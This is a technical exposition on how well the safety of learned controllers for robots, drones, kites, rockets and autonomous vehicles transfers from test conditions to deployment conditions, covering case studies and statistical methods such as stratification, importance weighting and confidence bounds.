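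In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) examined how well a mathematical proof holds up when the sensor behaves differently from its model. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car along corridors using lidar, which measures the distance to the walls along a set of laser rays. In their model, every ray returns the exact distance to the first wall it hits.

Using this model, they tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds when started anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. Their verification tool succeeded for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 rays. For the other five, it ran out of time or crashed, so it did not determine whether they were safe.

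The team then tested all twelve networks in a real corridor with the same dimensions. Each network made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the surfaces exposed. When a surface reflects a ray away, the lidar reports no obstacle in that direction, which *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as an apparent gap in the surroundings. The next table groups the networks by proof status and by training algorithm. DDPG and TD3 are reinforcement learning algorithms, and TD3 is a later version of DDPG designed to train more stably.

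| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 DDPG networks with a proof | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 DDPG networks without a proof | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 TD3 networks with a proof | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 TD3 network without a proof | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Exposing the reflective surfaces raised the crash rate from 9 to 37 percent, and nearly all of the increase came from the DDPG networks. The two DDPG networks with a proof crashed most often, one in all ten runs and the other in eight. The proofs assume that the lidar never reports a gap where there is a wall, so these crashes do not contradict them.

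When the surfaces were covered, networks with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs and networks without one in 45 of 50, which is practically the same rate. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless write that the proofs were strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. How hard it was to complete a proof may have been more informative. The tool split the strip of starting positions into small pieces and analysed each separately. Pieces 0.5 centimetres wide were small enough for the five TD3 networks, but the two DDPG networks needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres. The team takes this as a sign that the DDPG networks were more sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

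Once the researchers had seen the crashes, they could easily reproduce them in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. Four networks then completed 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of their simulated runs safely. In the real corridor with exposed surfaces, the same four had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs each. Neither algorithm produced a network that could withstand the fault.

Newer work tries to include more of the sensor's variation in the proof. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small network to generate the camera image for any state. The network also takes a few inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range, and the proof has to cover every image within those ranges. In an emergency braking problem with colour images, which nobody had verified before,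 their procedure either proved safety or found a failure for over 80 percent of the starting states. They note that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the image model is accurate. If the racing team had used this method with ranges for the corridor's dimensions but no input for reflected rays, the proof would still have missed the crashes.

### Delay, mass and motor strength

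Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, simulated a 1.5-kilogram quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers, and varied several conditions separately and then together. Their learned policy chooses one of 81 conventional feedback controllers ten times a second, rather than commanding the motors directly. The controllers differ in how quickly they correct errors.

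The researchers built two sets of 81 controllers. In the certified set, all controllers share one Lyapunov function, so in the ideal model the learned policy can switch among them in any order without leaving a safe region. In the uncertified set, each controller is stable on its own, but the same calculation found no shared function. They also tested a single controller from the certified set, with no learned policy.

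A run counted as unsafe if the drone came within 15 centimetres of the ground, strayed more than 6 metres sideways or tilted by more than 60 degrees. The team separately recorded whether the drone reached its target within 3.66 seconds. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of safe runs, then the percentage that met the deadline.

| Condition | One certified controller | Learned policy, certified set | Learned policy, uncertified set |
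|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Changed mass, inertia and motor effectiveness | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
| All four, with wind of 1.5 m/s | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

The learned policy with the uncertified set completed 800 runs safely in the first four conditions. With a delay of 60 milliseconds between sensing and control, only 4 of its 200 runs were safe. It still reached the target on time in most of the 200, so it probably lost control later in the ten-second run. A test that ended on arrival would have passed most of these runs.

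The proof behind the certificate assumes no delay, so it does not explain why the certified set stayed safe under the delay. The uncertified set also contains more aggressive controllers, the fastest of which are designed to correct position errors about a third faster than the fastest certified ones. Because the control law acts on the fourth derivative of position, they must react about three times as strongly to a given position error. Fast controllers generally tolerate less delay, so the failures could come from the controllers' speed, from switching among them, or from both. Running the fastest uncertified controllers one at a time, without switching, would help separate these explanations. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe, whether its controllers were certified or not.

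Changing the mass, inertia and motor effectiveness caused no unsafe runs, but most runs missed the deadline. If arriving late were dangerous, for example because the battery was running out, this would be the most serious single change for both certified versions. Certification also did not help meet the deadline in wind, where the certified learned policy was late in 18 percent of runs and the other two were always on time.

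The perfect safety scores come from only 40 test scenarios, which the team reused for every policy and condition. Forty safe runs out of 40 show a reliability of at least 93 percent with 95 percent confidence. The team trained each learned policy five times and flew each trained version through the same 40 scenarios, so the resulting 200 runs provide less evidence than 200 independent runs would. All tests took place in simulation.

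### Motion that varies at random

A designer can also go wrong by treating random variation as a fixed error. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) demonstrate this in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its controller comes from a mathematical model of the robot and is not a neural network, but a learned controller trained on the same model could have the same problem.

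The model's predictions differ from the behaviour of Gazebo, a more detailed simulator. The researchers therefore estimate a limit on this difference for every state and command, which they call the simulation gap, and design the controller to tolerate any difference up to that limit. Gazebo's results for the same state and command varied from run to run, but the researchers' earlier method assumed they were always the same. The controller it produced collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, although every run began from the same starting state.

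For the redesigned controller, the researchers averaged 1,000 simulator results for each sampled state and command, and added a margin for the uncertainty in the average. This controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state. The difference is too large to be chance, because the earlier controller's 44 collisions suggest a true rate of 3 to 6 percent, while zero collisions suggest a rate below about 0.3 percent.

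The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. It gives about a 96 percent probability that the robot's *average* path avoids the obstacles and reaches the target. The average path can be clear of obstacles even if some individual runs collide. For example, if half the runs passed 20 centimetres to the left of the planned path and hit a post there, and the other half passed 20 centimetres to the right, the average would still follow the plan exactly. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this and leave guarantees for individual paths to future work.

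The reported gap is also puzzlingly large. It is about 11 centimetres in each direction for a 10-millisecond step, in which the robot can travel at most 1 centimetre. No controller could counteract an error that large at every step. The collision counts are therefore better evidence for the redesign than the calculated guarantee is.

### Starting where the policy has not practised

A neural network fitted to examples can be accurate near those examples and inaccurate elsewhere. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, measured this for a simulated kite that tows a boat. Their networks imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They trained some networks on states from simulated flights under that controller, and others on states drawn uniformly from everywhere the kite could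 safely be. The table shows the mean squared difference between the networks' steering commands and the slower controller's.

| Training states | Error on states from flights | Error on all feasible states |
|---|---|---|
| From flights | 0.0087 | 0.2105 |
| All feasible states | 0.1642 | 0.0048 |

Networks trained on typical flights were at least 24 times less accurate on states from the wider region, and the reverse was also true. Typical flights lie inside the wider region, but probably few of the 80,000 training examples drawn from that region fell near them. Domain randomization can have the same problem if the ranges are so wide that few training episodes resemble the conditions in service.

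Karg and colleagues chose the networks trained on flights. They argue that poor accuracy elsewhere is not critical because the kite will stay near the flights the networks were trained on. The test flights do begin in a small region, where the three angles that describe the kite's position and orientation vary by only 2, 20 and 4 degrees. This region covers about one part in 36,000 of the combinations of angles that the model permits. The argument might not hold for a kite that a strong gust or a human pilot had taken well outside it. However, the errors in the table measure differences in steering, not how often such a kite would sink too low.

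Tsai and colleagues also tested their drone from more difficult starting states. In their main experiment, every run began at most about 3 percent of the way from the centre of the certified region to its boundary. In a separate test, they used five starting distances, the farthest about 95 percent of the way to the boundary. All 700 runs stayed safe, including those with a controller chosen at random from the certified set. This fits the proof, which covers every start in the region. But the test used only certified controllers under nominal conditions, so it does not show whether the drone could recover from the same starts with a 60-millisecond delay, or how the uncertified set would have performed.

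### The kite's guarantee under four distributions

The kite has to stay at least 100 metres above the water. It pulls hardest just above this limit, so the best controller in theory flies as low as it can, and small errors push the kite below the limit. To allow for such errors, Karg and colleagues generated the network's training examples with a higher limit, and they call the added height a backoff. With a backoff of 4 metres, the network learns from a controller that tries to stay above 104 metres.

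Four versions flew in 1,388 simulated one-minute runs. The runs used random starting angles, average winds, turbulence and sensor noise, and an uncertain glide ratio, a measure of the kite's aerodynamic efficiency.

| Backoff | Safe runs out of 1,388 | Lowest point of the fourth-worst run | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 | 1.68 m below the limit | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 0.27 m below the limit | 226.0 kN |
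| 4 m | 1,385 | 0.32 m above the limit | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 1.82 m above the limit | 222.2 kN |

A version passed if at most three runs were unsafe. A version that lets the kite sink too low in more than 2 percent of runs has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The version with a 2-metre backoff had eight unsafe runs and failed this strict test, although at the usual 95 percent confidence the same result would show a failure rate below about 1 percent. The versions with 4-metre and 6-metre backoffs passed.

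The backoff cut the controller's failure rate from more than half of its runs to 0.2 percent, and reduced the pull by only 1.5 percent. However, the low point of the fourth-worst run rose by only 2 metres, so the backoff did not add 4 metres of real clearance.

The original test drew the starting angles, average wind and glide ratio uniformly from fixed ranges. The team then retested the 4-metre version with these values drawn from normal, beta and Pareto distributions, using another 1,388 runs for each. One run was unsafe under the normal distribution, one under the beta and three under the Pareto, so the controller met the same standard each time. In the fourth-worst run, the clearance was 0.74 metres under the normal distribution and 0.56 metres under the beta, but only 0.04 metres under the Pareto, so a slightly harder test could have produced a fourth unsafe run.

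The original guarantee did not apply to the new distributions, so each set of 1,388 runs was a new test. The controller passed every test, which shows that its reliability did not depend closely on the uniform distribution. This is useful because nobody had measured the real distribution.

But the new distributions were not much harder than the original uniform one. For the average wind, the uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 0.58 metres per second, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other three. The normal and Pareto distributions can produce values outside the original range, but all three new distributions concentrate more of the runs around typical values. The turbulence and sensor noise stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test heavier-tailed gusts.

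The reduced clearance under the Pareto distribution may come from the kite's starting position rather than the distribution's long tail. According to the formulas in the paper, this distribution puts one starting angle near the end of its original range and another slightly beyond the end of its own range in every run. The kite therefore always started close to one corner of the original region. Starting all the uniform runs from that corner would show how much of the lost clearance comes from the starting position.

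Other controllers may not benefit from a backoff in the same way. It helped the kite because the errors were a few metres at most, the position of the limit was known, and there was room to fly higher. A racing car trained to stay farther from walls would still drive into a wall that its lidar does not detect. If a delay makes a drone oscillate increasingly widely, extra distance from obstacles postpones the crash but does not prevent it. A drone without enough thrust to resist the wind cannot keep the extra distance. The team did not test the versions with smaller backoffs under the other distributions, so the experiment does not measure how much the backoff contributed to passing those tests.

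### Conditions that are harmless one at a time

A tester who changes one condition and keeps the rest nominal can find out what caused a failure. But two changes can be harmless separately and dangerous together. In a simple model of a control loop with delay, the error $x$ changes according to

$$\dot x(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau), \qquad \text{stable only if } k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the correction and $\tau$ is the delay. Suppose a vehicle normally has $k$ = 10 per second and a delay of 80 milliseconds, so that $k\tau$ = 0.8. If the delay grows to 140 milliseconds, $k\tau$ rises to 1.4 and the loop is still stable. If the vehicle instead delivers its cargo and becomes a third lighter, the same command accelerates it 1.5 times as strongly, so $k\tau$ rises to 1.2 and the loop is again stable. With both changes, $k\tau$ is 2.1, and the vehicle's oscillations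 grow until it crashes.

The taxiing aircraft is an example from an actual network. When it started near the left edge of the runway, it was safe in the morning but not at night. A tester who tried this position only in the morning, and tested at night only from the centreline, would probably have seen no failure. To find the failure, the tester would have to vary lighting and starting position together.

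The drone study is weaker evidence for an interaction between conditions than its combined test suggests. The uncertified policy was unsafe in all 200 runs that combined wind, noise, delay and changed physical properties, but it was also unsafe in 196 of 200 runs with delay alone. Testing one condition at a time would have exposed the problem if delay had been included. Separate tests of only wind, noise and changed physical properties would have missed it, and testing those three together might have missed it too.

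The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. With five conditions that can each be normal or bad, changing one at a time takes 6 settings, while testing all combinations takes 32. With ten levels per condition, there are 100,000 combinations.

Drawing all the conditions at random for every run avoids this growth, because each combination then appears about as often as it does in the validation distribution. Rare combinations may still not appear at all. If two independent hazards each occur in 5 percent of runs, there is a 47 percent chance that no run in a test of 299 includes both. The tester can make the combination more frequent, but the raw failure rate will then overstate how often the controller fails in service.

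## Can results gathered under one distribution be converted to another?

A test with too many runs in a rare condition overstates the failure rate in service, and a test at a sheltered site understates the failure rate at an exposed one. The tester can correct both errors with simple arithmetic if they recorded the conditions of each run and know how often those conditions occur in service.

Suppose the landing controller makes 1,000 runs at sheltered site A, with these typical results:

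| Wind | Runs at A | Unsafe runs | Share of runs at A | Share of runs at B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Moderate | 190 | 2 | 19% | 35% | 1.84 |
| Strong | 10 | 2 | 1% | 15% | 15 |

The raw failure rate is 0.5 percent. To estimate the rate at exposed site B by *stratification*, the tester sorts the runs by wind into groups, or strata. The failure rates in the three groups are 0.125, 1.05 and 20 percent. The tester then weights each rate by that group's share of the wind conditions at B, which gives 0.50 × 0.125 + 0.35 × 1.05 + 0.15 × 20, or about 3.4 percent.

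*Importance weighting* weights each run by its likelihood ratio. Strong wind is 15 times as common at B as at A, so a failure in strong wind counts as 15 failures, while one in calm air counts as 0.625. The weights of the five failures add up to 34.3, which over 1,000 runs is again a failure rate of about 3.4 percent.

The two results agree because the runs fell into the groups in exactly A's proportions. In most samples they would differ slightly. Stratification requires dividing the conditions into groups, but then it needs only the run counts and each group's share at B. Importance weighting works without groups, but the tester has to know the probability of each condition both in the test and in service. That requirement is a practical reason to specify the validation distribution explicitly, as Jiang and Yang recommend.

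### Why the weights give the right average

Let $g(z)$ be the probability of operating condition $z$ in validation and $h(z)$ its probability in deployment. Each run gets the weight $w(z) = h(z)/g(z)$. Let $X$ be 1 if the run is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, so that its average at condition $z$ is $1 - p(z)$. The average weighted outcome is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}[\,w(z)\,X\,] = \sum_z g(z)\,\frac{h(z)}{g(z)}\,\bigl(1-p(z)\bigr) = \sum_z h(z)\,\bigl(1-p(z)\bigr)$$

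The validation probabilities cancel, leaving the failure rate under the deployment distribution. The weighted average is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repeated tests. For continuous conditions, an integral replaces the sum.

The cancellation works only if $g(z) > 0$ wherever $h(z) > 0$. Suppose 2 percent of landings at B are in freezing rain, which never occurs at A. The weighted average omits these landings, so the true failure rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher, and no one could detect this from the test data.

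The deployment shares also have to be correct. If strong wind makes up 20 percent of runs at B instead of 15, with correspondingly less calm air, the controller fails in 4.4 percent of runs there instead of 3.4. Finally, $p(z)$ has to be the same at both sites, which would not be true if "strong wind" meant sharper gusts at B than at the other site.

### What ten runs in strong wind are worth

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single test. Only 10 of the 1,000 runs at A were in strong wind, and each failure among them adds 1.5 percentage points to the estimate for B. If all ten runs are safe, which happens about one time in nine, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. Four failures, which are nearly as likely, raise it to 6.4 percent.

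A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 190 \times 1.84^2 + 10 \times 15^2} \approx 312$$

If all the weights were equal, the result would be 1,000. The ten runs in strong wind account for 70 percent of the denominator.

Even 312 is too high for this controller, because most of its failures at B occur in the runs with the largest weights. The standard error of the weighted failure rate, its typical error over repeated tests, is 2.1 percentage points. About 72 runs at B would give the same precision. Stratification reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, equivalent to about 90 runs at B.

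The remedy is to test in strong wind more often than it occurs, then weight the results by how often each wind condition occurs. The next table shows the standard error for site B when the tester divides about 1,000 runs among the wind conditions in different ways and stratifies the results.

| Runs in calm, moderate and strong wind | Standard error for B |
|---|---|
| 800, 190, 10 (as at A) | 1.92 points |
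| 500, 350, 150 (as at B) | 0.53 points |
| 333, 333, 333 | 0.39 points |
| 150, 300, 550 | 0.36 points |

The last division is close to the best possible, but finding it requires knowing the failure rates in advance. Dividing the runs into equal thirds works almost as well without that knowledge. It also improves the estimate for site A, where the standard error after weighting by A's shares is 0.19 points, compared with 0.21 for runs in A's own proportions. One test with plenty of difficult runs can therefore give more precise estimates for both sites than separate tests that each match one site's proportions.

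Weighting is much less effective when many quantities change at once. Suppose $d$ independent Gaussian quantities each have an average half a standard deviation higher in deployment than in validation. The effective sample size is then $n\,e^{-d/4}$. A thousand runs are equivalent to about 780 when one quantity shifts, 82 when ten do, and less than one when a hundred do. A gust history contains hundreds of random draws, so weighting each history by its full likelihood ratio usually leaves too few effective runs. The tester can instead stratify by a summary such as mean wind speed, if gusts at a given mean speed have the same distribution in validation and deployment.

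Converting results from harsh tests to mild conditions is easier than the reverse. If a Gaussian disturbance has a standard deviation in deployment more than 1.41 times as large as in validation, the importance weights have infinite variance. Occasional runs with enormous weights then dominate the estimate, and a standard error computed from the sample does not measure the estimate's uncertainty. Turbulence 50 percent stronger than in the tests would exceed this limit.

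### A rocket tested in mixed weather

The mix of conditions had a large effect on the measured success rate of one learned policy. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) reports 100,000 simulated rocket landings flown by a PPO policy. In each landing, a severity level between 0 and 1 scaled the wind, turbulence, gusts, sensor noise, and engine and control errors. The policy succeeded in 96.66 percent of all runs (95 percent confidence interval 96.54 to 96.77), but its success rate was 98.84 percent at severity zero and 88.07 percent in the highest severity band.

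The interval is less than a quarter of a percentage point wide. If weather from the highest band replaced a fifth of the tested mix, the success rate would fall to about 94.9 percent, well outside that interval.

Reweighting by severity can answer only some questions about this rocket. Because one number scales all the disturbances, severe wind tends to come with noisy sensors and unpredictable engine response. The 88.07 percent therefore doesn't apply to a launch site with strong winds but good sensors. The paper also states that its ranges are not calibrated to real flights, so the deployment shares are still missing. Reweighting also can't correct the definition of success, which for the full landing task doesn't require the rocket to be upright. In Chowdhury and Joshi's exploratory analysis, mean wind speed had the strongest association with success among the variables they measured,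 so it would be sensible to stratify by it.

### Making the test harsher on purpose

When failures are very rare, a tester can save many runs by choosing a harsher test distribution and reweighting the results to match the original one. This method, importance sampling, is standard in rare-event simulation.

Suppose each run contains one Gaussian disturbance, and the controller fails if the disturbance exceeds its mean by more than 4 standard deviations. The failure rate is then 0.003 percent, and estimating it with a standard error of 10 percent of its value takes about 3.2 million ordinary runs. If the tester instead raises the mean disturbance by 4 standard deviations, about half the runs fail. A failure at the threshold gets a weight of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, and failures under larger disturbances get less. About 450 of these runs give the same precision as the 3.2 million ordinary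 ones.

The weights convert a test in which half the runs fail into an estimated failure rate of 0.003 percent, using the Gaussian formula that the tester assumed for deployment. If real disturbances follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, the controller fails about 55 times as often as estimated, and the tester could not detect this from the 450 runs. Rare-event simulation reduces the computation needed, but the tester still has to choose the deployment distribution.

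The harsher distribution can also miss failures if it shifts disturbances in only one direction. If the controller fails just as easily under a disturbance of 4 standard deviations in the opposite direction, the shifted test will almost never include such a disturbance. The estimate is unbiased in theory, but almost every test will yield an estimate of about half the true failure rate. To avoid this, the tester has to know roughly which disturbances cause failures before choosing the test distribution.

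Adaptive stress testing is one way to find a controller's likely failures. A second learning algorithm chooses the disturbances during a simulated run. It receives a reward when the controller fails, and a larger one when the disturbances that caused the failure were probable, so it gradually finds likelier failures. This is useful for debugging, but the likelihood of one failure is not enough to work out how often the controller fails.

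Suppose each run contains 100 independent gusts. One controller fails only if the first gust exceeds 4 standard deviations, while another fails if any gust does. A search might return the same failure for both: a first gust of just over 4 standard deviations, followed by calm air. This failure is equally probable for the two controllers, but the first fails in 0.003 percent of runs and the second in 0.3 percent. The second rate is higher because it includes failures caused by the other 99 gusts, which the search did not report.

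Likewise, Chakraborty and Bansal's analysis did not show how often the painted side marking would lead the taxiing aircraft off the runway. That frequency came from separate random simulations and depends on how their starting states were drawn.

### Operational profiles and a bound for safe runs

Software engineers call the deployment distribution an operational profile. Musa (1999) defines it as the complete set of a system's functions, with the probability that each occurs. In his example of a telephone service, answered voice calls of one type make up 18 percent of use, unanswered calls of the same type 17 percent, and fax calls 15 percent.

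The profile also determines which faults matter. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013) point out in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process* that software with the fewest remaining defects can still be unreliable for users, because those defects may be in the parts they use most. They also note that testers usually don't know the profile before release and have to estimate it from similar products.

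The two-site calculation used observed failure rates. A safety system that passes every test has no observed failures, but the test may have included too few cases of some conditions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives a bound on such a system's probability of failure when conditions in operation are distributed differently from those in the test. Its main example is a nuclear protection system, which has to shut down a reactor in several classes of incident. The usual zero-failure bound in the safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that incidents are distributed the same way in testing as in operation.

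Let class $i$ have an unknown failure rate $q_i$, $n_i$ tests without a failure, and a share $p_i$ in operation. At 95 percent confidence, Bishop and Povyakalo allow every combination of failure rates that satisfies

$$\sum_i n_i\,q_i \le \ln 20 \approx 3$$

The failure rate in operation is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. It is highest when all the failures allowed by the first formula are in the class with the largest ratio of $p_i$ to $n_i$, because tests covered that class most thinly relative to its use. This gives the bound

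$$\sum_i p_i\,q_i \le 3\,\max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

When the profiles match, the bound is 3 divided by the number of tests. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the largest likelihood ratio of any class. Suppose another landing controller completes 1,000 runs at site A without a failure, ten of them in strong wind. The bound is 0.3 percent at A and 15 times as high, 4.5 percent, at B. For B, the 1,000 runs give no tighter a bound than 67 failure-free runs at B would. An exact calculation gives 3.9 percent for B, because the formula is conservative. A further 140 safe runs in strong wind and 160 in moderate wind would lower the bound for B to 0.3 percent.

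Putting the effective sample size of 312 into the zero-failure rule would be a mistake. It would give a bound of about 1 percent, but a controller that fails in a quarter of strong-wind runs, and never in other winds, would fail in 3.75 percent of runs at B and still have a 5.6 percent chance of completing all ten strong-wind runs at A safely. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger that is mathematically equivalent to this shortcut.

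In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, of which only 6 are in the rarest of five classes. If the classes are as common in operation as in testing, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If the rarest class makes up 10.2 percent of operation instead of 0.2 percent, the bound rises to 5.1 percent by the simple formula and 4.0 percent by exact calculation, while Ehrenberger's formula gives well under 1 percent. Adding 300 tests of the rarest class, a tenth more testing, lowers the bound in this second case to 0.22 percent.

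Extra tests of rare conditions therefore take little effort and protect against small errors in the profile. However, the method applies only to tests without failures and assumes that the incidents within each class stay the same.

### Evidence for autonomous vehicles

Acceptable failure rates for autonomous vehicles are so low that verifying them through road tests alone takes very many miles. Under the classical zero-failure rule, a vehicle must drive 275 million fatality-free miles to support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that it causes no more fatalities per mile than US human drivers (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*).

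Their alternative is the pessimistic Bayesian method that Salako and Zhao applied to correlated tests. If evidence from before the road test makes the assessor 90 percent confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident, it takes 476 million miles, about seven times as many.

All these figures assume a constant failure rate per mile, so a mile on an empty motorway counts as much as one in a crowded city. If some difficult type of road were 15 times as common in a new city as in the tests, the 275 million miles would count as only about 18 million under Bishop and Povyakalo's bound.

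*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the Bayesian method to vehicles that move to a new environment. It treats the failure rates before and after the move as two unknowns and uses partial knowledge of how they are related, for example that the new environment is less stressful. The assessor doesn't need a likelihood ratio for every condition but must justify the comparison between environments. This can be hard for a learned system. For the taxiing aircraft, neither morning nor night was easier overall, because each made different starting positions dangerous.

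Assessors also need sufficiently detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine the effect of a log that contains the number of failures but not their types. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. Before seeing the log, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor fails at most once in about 9 billion decisions.

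Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence in the claimed limit, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion more.

The type of error matters because a reliable monitor might make one type extremely rarely. A single error of that type is then strong evidence that the monitor is unreliable, but an assessor who pools the two types cannot see this. If earlier evidence sets a minimum only for the total failure rate, and not for each type, no number of correct decisions can restore the assessor's confidence. These are worst cases with illustrative numbers, and Salako and Muhammad do not change the operating conditions. But missing detail causes a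 similar problem for the landing controller. If a log records five unsafe runs but not the wind in each, an assessor cannot convert its results to site B.

Carmakers often prefer scenario-based testing, which concentrates on difficult situations, to driving long distances and waiting for those situations to occur. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that its results can be converted to an overall failure rate in the same way as in stratification, by multiplying the failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs and adding the products. Without those frequencies, passing a long list of scenarios does not establish a failure rate. An operational design domain states the limits of the conditions a vehicle is designed for but, unlike an operational profile, does not include their probabilities.

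The 2025 paper also shows that neither approach is always better at finding faults. Suppose there are ten types of scenario, and a fault causes failure in 2 percent of the runs of one type. A tester who runs each type 100 times has an 87 percent chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up 1 percent of normal driving, 1,000 runs sampled at random from normal driving would reveal the fault only 18 percent of the time. If it makes up half of normal driving, they would almost certainly reveal it. Random sampling is better at finding the faults that cause frequent failures in normal driving, and fixing those improves safety most. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

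Scenario tests often run in a simulator, whose failure rate may differ from the real one even when the mix of scenarios is right. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4 percent, with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 percent. They accept the simulator only if they can be 95 percent confident that the two estimates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. With these data, the confidence is 83 percent, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises it only to 91 percent.

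An improved simulator, with a near-miss rate of 2.9 percent, just passes. Its rate in a subsequent run of 50,000 scenarios is 2.83 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.69 to 2.98. That narrow interval applies to the simulator, while the 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a near-miss rate from about 2 to 5.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated results can narrow the range for the road only with further evidence that the simulator matches it, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

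## Can one guarantee hold for a whole family of distributions?

Reweighting test results works only if the tester knows how often each condition occurs in service. Often the tester knows only that service conditions will roughly resemble test conditions. The tester can instead choose an *ambiguity set*, a family of distributions that should include the real one, and prove a bound on the failure rate for every distribution in the set. Usually the set contains all distributions within a stated distance, called the radius, of the validation distribution. The bound depends heavily on how the tester measures that distance.

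### Four ways to measure a shift

Let $p$ be the failure rate under the validation distribution $G$ and $q$ the failure rate under the deployment distribution $H$. The tester knows $p$ and a limit on the distance between $G$ and $H$, but not $H$ itself.

The simplest limit is a cap on the likelihood ratio. If no condition is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in validation, no type of failure can be more than $c$ times as common either, so $q \le cp$. Three other measures add up differences over all conditions:

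$$d = \tfrac12\sum_z |h(z)-g(z)|, \qquad X = \sum_z \frac{(h(z)-g(z))^2}{g(z)}, \qquad D = \sum_z h(z)\ln\frac{h(z)}{g(z)}$$

The total variation distance $d$ is the share of runs that would have to change their condition to turn $G$ into $H$. The chi-squared divergence $X$ grows quickly when a condition that is rare in validation becomes common in deployment. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ is the average over deployment runs of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

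The bounds for these three measures rest on the data-processing inequality, which says that discarding information cannot increase the distance between two distributions. Suppose we discard everything about a run except whether it was safe. Two distributions with only two outcomes remain, with unsafe probabilities $p$ and $q$, and they cannot be further apart than $G$ and $H$ were. For two outcomes, the inequality becomes

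$$|q-p| \le d, \qquad \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le X, \qquad q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D$$

The first two give $q \le p + d$ and $q \le p + \sqrt{X\,p(1-p)}$. The third has no simple solution for $q$, but it is easy to solve by computer.

The next table applies all four bounds to the landing controller that fails in 0.47 percent of runs at sheltered site A and 3.4 percent at exposed site B. The last column gives the number of failure-free runs a tester would need at A to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a controller is 99 percent reliable under every distribution no farther from A's than B's is.

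| Measure | Distance from A to B | Bound on the failure rate at B | Failure-free runs needed at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 15 | 7% | 4,500 |
| Chi-squared | 2.21 | 11% | 67,000 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.385 | 15% | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 30% | No number is enough |

All four bounds are correct, but even the tightest is twice the true rate. The likelihood-ratio bound multiplies every failure by 15, even those in calm air, which is less common at B than at A. An ambiguity set contains distributions that no site would have, and the bound has to cover them too.

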